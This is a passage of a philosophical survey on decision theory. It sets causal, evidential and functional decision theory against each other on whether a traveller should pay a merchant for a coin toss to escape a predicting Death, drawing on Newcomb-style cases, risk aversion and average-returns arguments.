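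Chances can vary with your choice in an ordinary way if the predictor has not finished predicting. Lu describes a goalkeeper who watches a penalty taker's muscles and face before deciding which way to dive. A gadget that randomizes the kick at the last moment would deprive the goalkeeper of useful information, and CDT recommends using it even though it leaves a small scar. Ahmed's Death has already made his prediction, so a causalist needs some other reason to think the chances depend on what you do now.

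### Price's analogy with crystal balls

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, finds such a reason in Lewis's own work on chance. Lewis's Principal Principle requires your credence in an event to match what you take its chance to be. Lewis allowed an exception for "inadmissible" evidence. For example, if a reliable crystal ball shows a fair coin landing tails, you should expect tails.

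Price turns this exception into a betting game. God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet on heads pays $100, and a winning bet on tails pays $50. Satan then truthfully tells you that the coin lands tails in about 99 per cent of the tosses on which you bet. Betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25 if you calculate with the chances, but heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50 if you use Satan's evidence. Lewis's view of crystal balls favours betting on tails.

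Price then adds the option of not betting. Satan's information is now about what happens *if* you bet. Lewis's version of CDT excludes that kind of evidence from the weights, so it seems to recommend betting on heads. But nobody would turn down a free bet, so it would be strange if the extra option changed which side you should bet on.

In another version, a fair coin tossed at midnight determines whether an opaque box will contain $1,000,000. Satan says people who decline an extra $1,000 nearly always win the toss. The payoffs and correlations are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Price thinks that if you should listen to Satan about the coin, you should also take one box in Newcomb's problem.

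Price's proposal follows the philosopher Ned Hall, who denies that any evidence is inadmissible. Hall treats chance as an expert on how far one thing is evidence for another, so if a crystal ball shows tails, the coin's chances are unusual. Price treats causation in the same way. On his view, B causally depends on A if and only if an expert deciding whether to bring about A would count A as evidence about B. The contents of Newcomb's box then depend on your choice, so CDT itself recommends taking one box. Likewise, Death's entry depends on where you decide to go, so CDT recommends the merchant's coin.

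Price also allows you to keep the ordinary concept of causation if you treat these cases as exceptions in which it is rational to follow the evidence. You should then still take one box, and presumably still buy the coin, but against CDT's advice. This second way of speaking concedes that CDT gives the wrong answer, so only the first saves CDT from Ahmed's argument.

### Why causalists resist the analogy

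The causalist's main objection is that evidence about a fact does not give you control over it. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow imagines two boxes with identical contents. Both contain $100 if a perfect predictor foresaw that you would take the left box, and $10 if she foresaw that you would take the right. An evidentialist would pay up to $90 to take the left box. A friend who could see inside would think this a waste, because the right box holds the same amount and your choice changes only what you believe about it.

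In Damascus, a friend who had read Death's book would never rank the coin first, because you could avoid Death for free by going to the city not named in the book. But if you were otherwise going to the named city, the friend would be glad to see you buy the coin toss. The fee therefore isn't as plainly wasted as the $90. Gallow himself thinks the dependence of CDT's advice in Damascus on what you expect to do is a problem for the theory, although he thinks there is something right in that advice.

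Gallow also shows how a causalist can use a crystal ball without accepting Price's view of causation. Suppose that a bet on heads costs $50 and pays $150, and an oracle has told you that the fair coin will land tails. A formula that uses the 50 per cent chance of heads values the bet at $25, which is badly wrong given what you know. Gallow instead holds fixed how the coin will actually land, since your bet has no influence on it. You are confident that it will land tails, so you expect to lose $50 by betting.

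This also answers Price's game with the option not to bet. If the coin is fair when you don't bet, and b is your credence that you will bet, your credence in tails is 0.5 + 0.49b. Betting on tails is better than betting on heads when that credence is above two thirds, or when b is above about 0.34. Someone who expects to accept a free bet should therefore choose tails, even under CDT. The same person can take both boxes in the midnight version, because the extra $1,000 is worth having however the coin lands.

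Price can reply that this begs the question, since he disputes the claim that the coin or the prediction would have been the same whatever you did. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, develop this reply from an example by Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. In Price and Liu's version, saying it costs him a little money. If a causalist objects that causes cannot come after their effects, Price and Liu ask why that should stop the man from using a method that works. If the causalist instead defines causation by what it is rational to do, the definition cannot settle whether saying "Click!" is rational.

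A causalist can answer that Death's success has an ordinary explanation, which is that your character led to both his prediction and your choice. Price accepts a similar point about a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. A smoker who already knows about her urge to smoke learns nothing more about the gene from her decision, so giving up does not protect her. If Death relied only on inclinations that you could notice in yourself, you would likewise learn nothing new about his location from your choice, and Price's view would give you no reason to pay.

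Price and Liu suggest looking at how people who follow each policy would do in the long run. Smokers who quit to avoid the gene get cancer as often as those who carry on, so quitting fails their test. If Death's record also holds for people who examine their own inclinations, half of the travellers who buy the coin survive, compared with 1 in 100 of those who don't, so paying passes. The causalist can accept these figures and still deny that they show what would have happened to a particular buyer if that buyer had gone straight to a city instead.

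### A chance-based reply to another of Ahmed's arguments

In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper use chances to answer Ahmed on a different subject. Ahmed and Adam Caulton had described bets on two devices linked by quantum entanglement, which give the same reading whenever they are on the same setting. They argued that a causalist who sees no causal link behind this pattern must allow for mismatched readings, and can end up betting against quantum theory.

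Koberinski and colleagues reply that your credence that S would happen if you did A should equal the chance of S given A. Quantum theory supplies these chances. CDT can use them whether or not the link between A and S is causal, so this approach might seem to help with the merchant's coin.

Koberinski and colleagues still recommend taking both boxes in a small version of Newcomb's problem. You can see $50 in one box, and the other contains $1,000 if a personality test you took two days ago predicted you would leave the $50. If the test is right 60 per cent of the time, evidential decision theory values leaving the $50 at $600 and taking both boxes at $450. But they say leaving the $50 cannot raise your chance of getting the $1,000. Death's prediction is just as settled as the test result, so their reasoning gives a causalist no grounds for buying the coin.

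Rabinowicz's *Letters from Long Ago* gives another chance-based version, which uses "centered" chances. Roughly, if you actually choose an option, the outcome that would follow from it is the one that does follow. Centering matters in cases like the oracle's, where you have information about the outcome beyond its chance. You have no such information about the merchant's coin, so it is still worth 5 − Δ.

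### The argument from the worst case

A separate argument for the coin comes from game theory and does not require Death's location to depend on your choice. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the standard advice is to choose the strategy with the highest guaranteed average payoff. Under this *security* rule, the best strategy in Death in Damascus is Harper's even mixture, in which you go to each city with probability one half. Every other mixture guarantees less.

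The merchant's coin guarantees you an average of 5 − Δ. Each city guarantees you only 0, because Death may be there. The security rule therefore recommends the coin at any fee below 5. It also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that guarantees $1,000 and taking one box could leave you with nothing.

The security rule ignores how likely the worst case is, so it is not a version of causal expected utility. Suppose a reliable friend has read the book and you are 99 per cent sure that Death is in Damascus. Going to Aleppo has a causal expected utility of 9.9, but under the security rule you should still pay for the coin. You should also pay under this rule if Death has no predictive skill and picks a city at random, although causalists and evidentialists would both refuse.

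What the rule recommends also depends on what counts as a worst case. In Ahmed's four-column table, the worst result of buying the coin is −Δ, which is lower than 0, the worst result of choosing a city yourself. The rule favors the coin only if you average over heads and tails but not over Death's location. Game theorists average this way because an opponent may respond to the odds you choose but cannot respond to the result of the toss.

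The two methods are easy to confuse because they can agree about a free coin. The free coin has the best guarantee, and when p is one half it also ties with the cities for the highest causal expected utility. The methods disagree once the coin carries a fee, because it then has lower causal expected utility than the cities but still has the best guarantee.

The methods can also yield different odds. A bonus for being in Damascus moves the resting point of deliberation away from even odds, but an even toss is still best under the security rule. *Decisions in dynamic settings* describes Harper as starting with CDT's rule of maximizing expected utility and then adding ideas from Jeffrey and game theory. A causalist who buys the coin for its guaranteed payoff relies on one of those additions and has to explain why it should override the higher expected utility of going straight to a city.

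## Testing whether the randomness itself does the work

Someone who buys the coin for its guaranteed average payoff loses the guarantee when the coin lands. After heads, for example, the buyer is due to ride to Aleppo, and Death may be there. If the merchant is still around, then under the security rule the buyer should keep paying for new tosses until they run out of money or the night ends.

Zollman uses reversals like this to test decisions to randomize, comparing how good a random choice looks before the toss with how good it looks once you know the result. An ordinary expected utility maximizer always passes, because she randomizes only between options she considers equally good. Someone who strictly prefers randomizing may feel worse off after seeing the result and want to toss again. An evidentialist strictly prefers the merchant's coin to either city, so it matters whether she would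 still be content to follow it after it landed.

### Obeying the coin or ignoring it

Suppose Death can foresee the purchase but nothing after it, and you have paid and the coin has landed heads. The toss had no connection with Death's location, so your credence that he is in Damascus is still q. He couldn't foresee your next move, so it is no evidence about where he is. Under both CDT and EDT, therefore, with the fee already spent, going to Aleppo is worth 10q and staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − q).

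If q is one half, each city is worth 5, so you lose nothing by obeying the coin and the evidentialist's purchase passes Zollman's test. But you also lose nothing by disobeying it. You could watch the coin land heads, stay in Damascus anyway, and still have an even chance of survival.

If q is 0.7, you should go to Aleppo however the coin lands. If you buy the coin intending to do this, you expect 7 − Δ, compared with 5 − Δ if you intend to obey the coin. Zollman describes a similar trick with two cookies. Your host will think you greedy if you take the larger one and falsely modest if you take the smaller, but he will approve if he sees you toss a coin to decide. If you could fool him, you would toss the coin and take the larger cookie whatever the result.

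Neal holds that a random choice is rational only if you will not regret its result. He gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which randomizing meets this condition and also does better than always taking one box or always taking both. The predictor simulates you three times and predicts whatever most of the simulations choose. You can't tell whether you are a simulation, and you expect every copy of you to randomize with the same odds. The best policy is to take one box with probability of about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one. At those odds, taking one box and taking both look equally good, so you have no reason to regret either result.

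The merchant's coin also meets Neal's condition when q is one half, although a causalist who bought it would still regret the fee.

### If Death can foresee the walk

Zollman also considers an oracle who may be able to read your mind after the toss. If you see heads and decide to go to Aleppo, such an oracle can detect your decision, so you want "yet another coin". If the oracle can read your mind only before the toss, you can follow the coin without regret.

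In Ahmed's story, Death wrote his entry weeks ago. If he couldn't foresee the toss, he also couldn't foresee where a buyer who obeys the coin would go, because anyone who knew she would go to Aleppo could infer that the coin would land heads. He might know that she would go to Aleppo on heads and stay in Damascus on tails, but this would not help him choose where to wait.

A buyer therefore has reason to want another coin only if Death makes his entry after the toss or could foresee the toss. If he could foresee it, she should not have bought even the first coin, and a second coin of the same kind would be no better.

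If Death reads her mind after the toss and then makes his entry, she can protect herself by not learning the result. The merchant could toss the coin out of sight and carry her to the chosen city in a closed wagon. Her ignorance would help only because Death was getting his information from her.

### Unpredictability without a coin

Zollman thinks the case for randomizing in Death in Damascus confuses being uncertain about your own action with being unpredictable to someone else. Only being unpredictable to Death helps. If you could go to Aleppo for certain and the oracle couldn't predict it, that would be just as good as tossing a coin.

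He illustrates the difference with a simplified poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. Each player puts in $1. The bettor has a hidden card with a number between 0 and 1, and the responder's card is face up. The bettor can bet $2 or check, and the higher card wins unless the responder folds. If the responder's card is 0.5, the bettor should always bet when her card is higher and bluff half the time when it is lower. She could toss a coin to decide when to bluff, or bluff whenever her card is below 0.25 and check when it is between 0.25 and 0.5. With the second method, as soon as she sees her card, she knows what she will do, but the responder is no better able to tell when she is bluffing.

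In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe a case in which you can become unpredictable without a random device. In "The Semi-Frustrater", a white box and a black box have matching buttons. One box contains $100 and the other is empty, and you get the contents of the box whose button you press. A predictor has scanned half of your brain and put the money in the box she expects you not to choose. She is right 90 per cent of the time about people who press with their right hand, but only 50 per cent of the time about those who use their left. You get an extra $5 for using your right hand.

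Under EDT, pressing a button with your left hand is worth $50 and pressing one with your right is worth $15. But you would get $5 more by pressing the same button with your right hand, whichever box has the money. Using your left hand is like paying the merchant for a camel that Death cannot track, when you could ride to the same city on your own camel for free.

Spencer and Wells think you are rationally required to use your left hand. They therefore reject the principle that you should never choose an option if another is better in every state you can't influence, and they defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem on other grounds. Buying the merchant's coin doesn't violate this principle, because the coin mixes the two cities, so neither city is better than the coin in both states. But the evidentialist's prospects improve because Death can't predict where the coin will send them.

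### A coin as part of a longer plan

Buying the coin and then obeying it is a plan with two steps. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* gives a case, "Newcomb Insurance With A Coin", where the best plan involves a coin but someone who chooses one step at a time may not use it. Schwarz adapted the case from an example of Ahmed's.

In the first stage, you face a transparent box that is empty and an opaque box that contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box. You can take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor always foresees which of these three options you choose, but not how the coin will land. In the second stage, before seeing what is in the opaque box, you must bet on whether she correctly predicted how many boxes you took. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

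The table shows the total payoff of each plan, averaged over heads and tails where there is a toss.

| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet she was right | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet she was wrong | $125 | $25 |

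If you choose both steps together, the only ratifiable plan is to toss the coin and bet that she was wrong. If you toss, she is equally likely to have predicted one box or two, so this plan is worth $75 and no other plan is worth more. Taking one box and betting that she was right would bring $125, but you can't settle on that plan, because if you expected to follow it, you would expect to get $175 by taking both boxes and betting against her.

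If you make the choices separately, you can settle on taking one box in the first stage, since the transparent box is empty and taking both would gain you nothing. Once you have taken one box, you are certain that the predictor foresaw it, so you bet that she was right and leave with $125. Schwarz calls the view behind this advice "best-equilibrium CDT", on which you choose the ratifiable option that brings the best news. "Permissive CDT" allows any ratifiable option, so it also lets you toss the coin and then bet against the predictor.

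Schwarz explains that people who control both steps at once do worse because the predictor gives them worse options. Their opaque box contains $100 only half the time. Whatever the box contains, the coin plan is at least as good as taking one box and betting that the predictor was right. Both plans average $125 if the box contains $100, but if it is empty, the coin plan averages $25 and the other loses $75. So a coin can belong to the best plan even though best-equilibrium CDT would not choose it when the time came to toss it.

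### Replacing the coin with a sure payment

You can also test whether randomness matters by removing it from the merchant's offer. Suppose that instead of a coin toss, he offers a guaranteed outcome worth 5 − Δ. For example, he might smuggle you beyond Death's reach, to a life in exile that you would value at 4.

A causalist will refuse this payment too, because it is worth the same as the coin and so less than the better city. An evidentialist will accept it, as she would the coin.

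Spencer and Wells use the same structure in "The Frustrater". You can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes contain $100 between them, and a reliable predictor has divided the money according to what she expects you to take:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

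These figures, divided by ten, match the merchant's sure payment at a fee of 1. The causal expected utilities of the two boxes always add up to $100, so CDT rates one of them above the envelope. Spencer and Wells think you are rationally required to take the envelope. They say Ahmed's work helped inspire the case, and Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* calls it a variant of "Dicing with Death".

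Spencer and Wells assume that you either can't randomize or would suffer for doing so. CDT still rules out the envelope, so its case against the merchant's coin doesn't depend on a special objection to chance. It rules out both offers because each is worth less than the average of the two alternatives.

That condition is easy to miss. Spencer and Wells offer a realistic parallel in which a commuter can take a ferry or either of two highways, one slightly faster than the ferry and the other much slower. Like-minded commuters tend to crowd onto the same road, so choosing a highway is evidence that the other one is faster. Suppose the fast highway saves 5 minutes over the ferry and the slow one takes 60 minutes longer. A commuter who thinks each highway is equally likely to be the fast one expects to lose 27.5 minutes by driving, so CDT recommends the ferry. The example matches "The Frustrater"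 only if the fast highway saves more time than the slow one adds.

Borchert and Spencer also double the money in the boxes to $200, leaving $40 in the envelope. EDT still recommends the envelope, because a reliable predictor will have emptied whichever box you take. But a theory that Dmitri Gallow proposed in 2020 now recommends the boxes, though it recommended the envelope in the original case. It compares how much you would lose by taking a box with how much you would forgo by taking the envelope. If you take a box, you can expect to get $40 less than the envelope contains. Taking the envelope means forgoing $10 in the original case and $60 in the doubled one. Borchert and Spencer object that the predictor is just as frustrating as before.

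### Why risk aversion favours the payment but not the coin

The coin and the sure payment differ for someone who dislikes risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that dislike of risk explains why the envelope is attractive. He uses a theory by Lara Buchak that gives less weight to an option's better outcomes. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, the risk-weighted value is

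worst outcome + (best outcome − worst outcome) × w(chance of the best outcome)

The function w represents your attitude to risk. If w(x) = x, you get ordinary expected utility. Solomon's example of risk aversion is w(x) = x², which reduces the weight of an even chance from one half to one quarter. These weights apply to utilities, which already account for extra money mattering less to the rich, so they represent additional caution. The theory remains causal as long as the probabilities are your present credences in states you can't influence.

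In "The Frustrater", suppose your credence is 0.5 that the predictor expected you to take the envelope, and 0.25 for each of the two boxes. Each box has an ordinary expected value of $50 but only $31.25 with Solomon's weights, so you take the $40 envelope. The table applies the same weights to the merchant's two offers, with a fee of 1.

| Credence that Death is in Damascus (p) | Damascus | Aleppo | Coin | Sure payment |
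|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 4 |

The sure payment is best when p is between about 0.37 and 0.63, but the coin is never best. At p = 0.5, the coin offers the same odds of survival as either city but costs a fee. At any other credence, the better city offers more than the coin's even chance of survival. This is true for every w that gives likelier outcomes at least as much weight as less likely ones, so no such attitude to risk would lead a causalist to buy the coin.

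Solomon reaches a slightly different verdict, that a risk-averse causalist will be indifferent between the coin and the two cities. He sets the fee aside, but a fee would give an indifferent agent a reason to refuse the coin. His claim that all three options offer the same probability of survival holds only when p is one half. He assumes that Death cannot foresee the purchase, though this does not affect the value of a fair coin.

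His explanation is that the coin replaces a chance of dying that is already 1 or 0 with a chance of one half, which helps if it was 1 and hurts if it was 0. If you think the two cases are equally likely, you have no more reason to welcome the change than to fear it.

Risk aversion makes the sure payment a stable choice in Damascus, but it doesn't make the envelope a stable choice in "The Frustrater". If you are certain to accept the merchant's payment and q is one half, each city is an even gamble worth 2.5, so you have no reason to change your mind. But if you are certain to take the envelope, you should expect to find $50 in each box, so taking a box would bring $10 more with almost no risk. Assuming the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, Solomon finds that deliberation ends with all three options tied and a credence of about 0.85 that you will take the envelope. He concludes that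 a risk-averse causalist may take the envelope but is not always required to.

This is enough for Solomon to answer an extension of the case by Jack Spencer, in which you can enter a room where you get $35 or one where you face "The Frustrater". An ordinary causalist takes the $35. She could take an envelope containing $40 in the Frustrater's room, but she expects that she would choose a box instead and find it empty. Solomon's risk-averse causalist can enter the Frustrater's room expecting to take the envelope.

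Causalists who think risk aversion is irrational can instead dismiss the envelope's appeal as a product of risk aversion. Neither reply works for the merchant's coin, because people who want to buy the coin cannot be looking for a safe option.

They might, however, be avoiding unknown odds. Zollman discusses people who use a range of probabilities instead of a single credence and choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. If your evidence supports only a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for p, each city's expected utility could be as low as 3, while the coin and the sure payment are worth 4 throughout the range. A causalist who follows this rule will prefer either offer to choosing a city. In *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, Borchert (2023) argues that his main example, "The Frustrater", fails as a counterexample to CDT if evidence can be unspecific (roughly,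 too vague to support one precise credence). He thinks the same considerations apply to Ahmed's cases.

Zollman's test still distinguishes the two offers. If you buy the coin, it lands heads, and your range for Death's location has not narrowed, then going to Aleppo has a lowest expected utility of 3. Another toss is worth 4 even after a second fee, so under the rule you should pay again. If you accept the sure payment instead, you will not have to choose a city later.

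## Judging whether refusing the coin counts against the theory

Half of the travellers who buy the merchant's coin survive, while Death catches nearly everyone who goes straight to a city. Causalists accept these survival rates but dispute whether the rates make buying the only rational choice, as Ahmed's argument requires.

### A goalkeeper who has closed his eyes

Lu thinks people favour the coin because they are imagining a different case, like that of the goalkeeper who watches you for clues before he dives. In that case, CDT recommends using the gadget that randomizes your kick, even though it leaves a small scar.

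Lu then supposes that the goalkeeper is so confident that he makes his prediction when you step onto the pitch and keeps his eyes closed until he dives. He still saves 99 per cent of penalties. Lu hopes most readers will agree that you should leave the gadget alone, since it can no longer hide anything from the goalkeeper. Death resembles this goalkeeper because he wrote his entry long ago. According to Lu, people who want the coin are picturing a Death who is still watching, just as people who take one box in Newcomb's problem half-believe that their choice can affect what is inside.

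Readers may also reject the gadget because they don't believe a goalkeeper could do so well with his eyes closed. Count a goal as 10 and the scar as 1. If his accuracy falls to 55 per cent when he stops watching, an ordinary kick is worth 4.5 and a randomized one is worth 4, so even an evidentialist would do without the gadget. If his accuracy stays at 99 per cent, she values an ordinary kick at 0.1 and uses the gadget. Lu answers that anyone who can believe in Death's foresight should be able to believe in the goalkeeper's. That is fair, but once you do believe in it, the example is Ahmed's problem in a football setting, and people who would pay the merchant can say you should use the gadget too.

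Lu's account may explain some people's first reaction, but it doesn't explain why everyone who favours the coin does so. Soares and Levinstein state that Death's prediction is already irrevocable when you buy the coin, and they still find it clear that you should buy it.

### Paying with your arms

When the merchant wants your arms in exchange for the coin, expecting to hand them over gives you a strong reason to ride straight to Aleppo instead. In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz uses this case to suggest that the coin looked so attractive because people assume one of the options must be rational, notice that choosing either city is a mistake, and conclude that they should buy the coin. If none of the options is rational, this inference fails, because the problems with choosing either city don't make buying the coin a good choice.

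This blocks Ahmed's premise that buying is uniquely rational. But you can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing means staying in Damascus, and you may still want to know which of the three bad options is least bad. Schwarz himself ranks deciding to buy above deciding on either city. Ahmed could therefore weaken his premise to say only that buying is better than the alternatives. Ordinary CDT would still conflict with this weaker premise, because it always ranks at least one city above the coin.

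The high price also makes the reason against buying look stronger than it is in Ahmed's case. Someone who expects to buy the coin can gain only the fee by changing plans, which is a lot if the fee is their arms and very little if it is a penny. But whatever the merchant charges, changing plans gains nearly the whole value of a life for someone who expects to ride to Aleppo.

### What the survival figures compare

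In a 2012 paper, Ahmed and Huw Price also defended the general principle that if everyone knows a strategy that is irrational according to CDT will do better on average than the one that is rational according to CDT, then it is rational to follow the first strategy. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) quotes this principle. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument and usually discuss it in connection with Newcomb's problem.

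The standard causalist reply, which Lu takes from Joyce, is that the two groups in Newcomb's problem have different opportunities. People who take both boxes usually find the opaque box empty, so they can get at most $1,000. People who take only the opaque box usually find it full, and they too would have got $1,000 more by taking both. On this view, the average winnings mostly reflect who had the better boxes to choose from.

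This reply works less well in Damascus. The table compares what each group gets with what its members would have got by choosing differently while the prediction stayed the same. It assumes that the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the fee is 1, and Death is equally likely to be in either city when someone buys the coin toss.

| Group | Average result | Average if they had chosen differently |
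|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $991,000 by taking both |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $10,000 by taking one |
| Buy the coin | 4 | 5 by going straight to a city |
| Go straight to a city | 0.1 | 4 by buying the coin |

In Newcomb's problem, both one-boxers and two-boxers do better by taking two boxes, so a causalist can give everyone the same advice. In the Damascus case, people who bought the coin toss would have saved the fee by going straight to a city, but people who went straight to a city would have gained 3.9 by buying the toss.

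Every traveller who died had the opportunity to survive by going to the other city. Lu concludes that CDT is not to blame for the bad hand Death deals you, but every traveller has one safe city and one fatal one, and those who refuse the coin nearly always choose the fatal one. A causalist can answer that they didn't know which city was safe, and that at least one city looked better than the coin given what they believed. But this answer relies on the travellers' beliefs, and they also believed that they would almost certainly choose the wrong city.

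Lu adds that one could invent a demon who punishes people for deliberating as causalists, and that this would hardly refute CDT. In *Functional Decision Theory*, which proposes a rival to both CDT and EDT, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) accept that some problems are unfair in this way. They imagine a predictor who rewards only people who decide by picking the option that comes first alphabetically. But they distinguish rewarding people for how they decide from rewarding them for what they are predicted to do. Ahmed's Death does not respond to how people decide, so an evidentialist who had no coin to buy would die as reliably as a causalist.

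### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes to judge decision theories by thought experiments modelled on scientific trials, and asks what such a trial should vary. If you vary the theory that people follow, those whose theory recommends buying the coin toss do far better, because half of them live. The advantage is less clear if you vary only the act, because a traveller who pays, sees heads and rides to Aleppo meets the same fate as one who rides there without paying, but has also lost the fee.

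Suppose an experimenter ran a randomized trial, drawing lots to decide which travellers would buy the coin, go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus. If Death could not foresee the draw, half of the travellers in each city would survive, and the buyers would survive at the same rate but lose the fee. The draw would already have given everyone the unpredictability that the merchant sells. Greene concludes that people who insist on buying may have to deny that rationality depends on the causal effects of acts.

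In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) criticizes Soares and Levinstein for calling EDT right and CDT wrong about Death in Damascus without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. Sjölander measures a theory's performance by the average result if some intervention, such as a change in education, made a whole population follow it. By this measure, the result in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the theory people follow causally affects the prediction.

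The timing of the lessons matters for the coin too. If they come before Death writes his entries, he foresees what the pupils will do, so evidentialists average 4 and causalists average 0.1. If they come afterwards, and his entries have no connection with where the pupils now go, the causalists survive half the time without paying and average 5. Ahmed stipulates that Death's record holds for people who reason as you do, which favours the first set of figures. But a causalist already standing in front of the merchant can say that she is asking what to do now, and that no change in her education could alter an entry Death made weeks ago.

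### A game that evidentialists lose

Weatherson argues that evidentialists can't consistently rely on average returns, because EDT sometimes does predictably worse than a causal theory. His example is a game against a demon who is almost perfect at predicting your strategy. A fair coin lands, and you see the result but the demon does not. You announce "Up" or "Down", and the demon then guesses how the coin landed. If your announcement tells the demon nothing, or comes as a surprise, the demon guesses at random. Your payoffs are as follows:

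| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and you say Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, and you say Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, and you say Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, and you say Down | 0 | 44 |

According to every theory, you should say Up after heads. Suppose the coin lands tails. If the demon expected you to say Down after tails, saying Down reveals how the coin landed and gets you 44. If the demon expected you to say Up whatever happened, saying Up reveals nothing, and you get 40 or 28 with equal probability, an average of 34. An evidentialist compares 44 with 34 and says Down. But then her announcements always reveal how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

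Weatherson compares her with a follower of the causal theory that Gallow proposed in 2020, which also counts what you would get if the demon had predicted wrongly. After tails, Up is worth 34 if the demon expected Up and 40 if it expected Down. Down is worth 22 and 44 in the same two cases. Up has the higher total, so Gallow's follower says Up after tails as well as after heads. The demon can then only guess, and the four possible payoffs of 40, 400, 40 and 28 average 127.

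Weatherson does not take this as a refutation of EDT. If you replace the 400 with a smaller number, x, the follower of Gallow's theory averages (108 + x)/4, which is less than 42 when x is below 60. But x is a payoff after heads, when followers of both theories choose Up. Which theory's follower averages more therefore depends on a number that has nothing to do with the choice on which the theories disagree.

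Ian Wells had given an earlier example of this kind. Ahmed objected that its comparison was unfair because followers of the two theories had different evidence about their own later choices. Weatherson replies that in Newcomb's problem, people who take one box and people who take both also have different beliefs about what they face. In his own game, the two players have the same beliefs after tails.

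Neal rejects the average-returns argument for realistic predictors on other grounds. He imagines pairs of embezzlers who can each let a $1,000,000 payment to their partner go through or cancel it and gain $1,000. If the pairs are drawn at random from one population, those who let the payment go through end up $1,000 worse off on average. They could do better only if the population were split into groups, some more cooperative than others, and people were always paired within their own group. Nobody controls which group they belong to, so Neal thinks you should still take the $1,000. This explanation only partly fits the merchant's customers, because buyers get their even chance of survival from the coin. Only the poor record of the people who refuse depends on a correlation they can't control.

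Weatherson's game undermines the principle that you should always follow the policy with the higher average return. Someone could still judge that you should buy the coin in this case, because that judgement doesn't require any general view about averages. But Ahmed then has to rest his case on that judgement, which Lu and Schwarz don't share.

### Why EDT buys, and what else it pays for

EDT recommends buying the coin because doing so is evidence that you will survive. It doesn't require any further connection between your choice and Death's location, and its critics object that it therefore recommends paying for worthless good news.

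Soares and Levinstein give the example of "XOR Blackmail". You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor has found out whether the rumour is true, and has decided to send you a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is the case:

- The house has no termites, and you will pay when you get the letter.
- The house has termites, and you will not pay when you get the letter.

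The letter arrives and explains all this. If you pay, you can be sure you have no termites, and if you refuse, you can be sure you do, so EDT values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000. EDT recommends paying, although paying doesn't affect whether you have termites. CDT recommends keeping your money. Soares and Levinstein prefer this example to the more familiar smoking lesion case, partly because an evidentialist can't answer it by saying that you already know your own inclinations.

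The averages depend on whom you count, because willingness to pay affects when someone gets the letter but not whether their house has termites. Among people who get the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. But if 1 house in 100 has termites, then among everyone the predictor investigates, people who would refuse lose an average of $10,000, all of it to termites. People who would pay lose the same $10,000 to termites, plus $1,000 whenever their house is sound, for an average of $10,990.

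Buying the merchant's coin comes out better on both ways of counting, provided that Death visits people regardless of whether they would buy. So you can condemn paying the blackmailer and still approve of buying the coin, but not by following EDT.

Neal gives a less exotic example. A voter is both tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She supports the liberal candidate. She thinks her decision to vote is evidence about whether other conscientious people will vote, but not about anyone else. Since most conscientious people are conservative, according to EDT she should stay at home. Neal thinks the small chance of affecting the result may be a good reason for a selfish voter to stay at home, but that EDT's reason is bizarre.

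### Why FDT buys

Functional decision theory (FDT) is an attempt at a theory that recommends buying the coin but not paying the blackmailer. Under FDT, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever it is run, including inside a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and both add 6288 to 1048, both will show 7336. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same sum. Similarly, your choice and an accurate prediction of it both depend on the output of your decision procedure. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*.

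FDT has the same form as CDT, but you imagine changing something different:

F(A) = Σ P(K | do(your procedure outputs A)) u(A, K)

The "do" means supposing that your procedure recommends A and letting everything that depends on the recommendation change with it. If your procedure recommended Aleppo, a perfect Death would have written Aleppo in his book, so riding there is worth 0. Staying in Damascus is worth 0 for the same reason. If your procedure recommended the coin, Death would have foreseen the purchase but not the toss, and with a fee of 1 the coin is worth 4. EDT gives the same values, but FDT reaches them by treating Death's entry as dependent on your procedure.

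Whether you have termites doesn't depend on your decision procedure. Soares and Levinstein calculate that paying the blackmailer costs $1,000 whether or not you have them, so an FDT agent refuses, as a CDT agent does.

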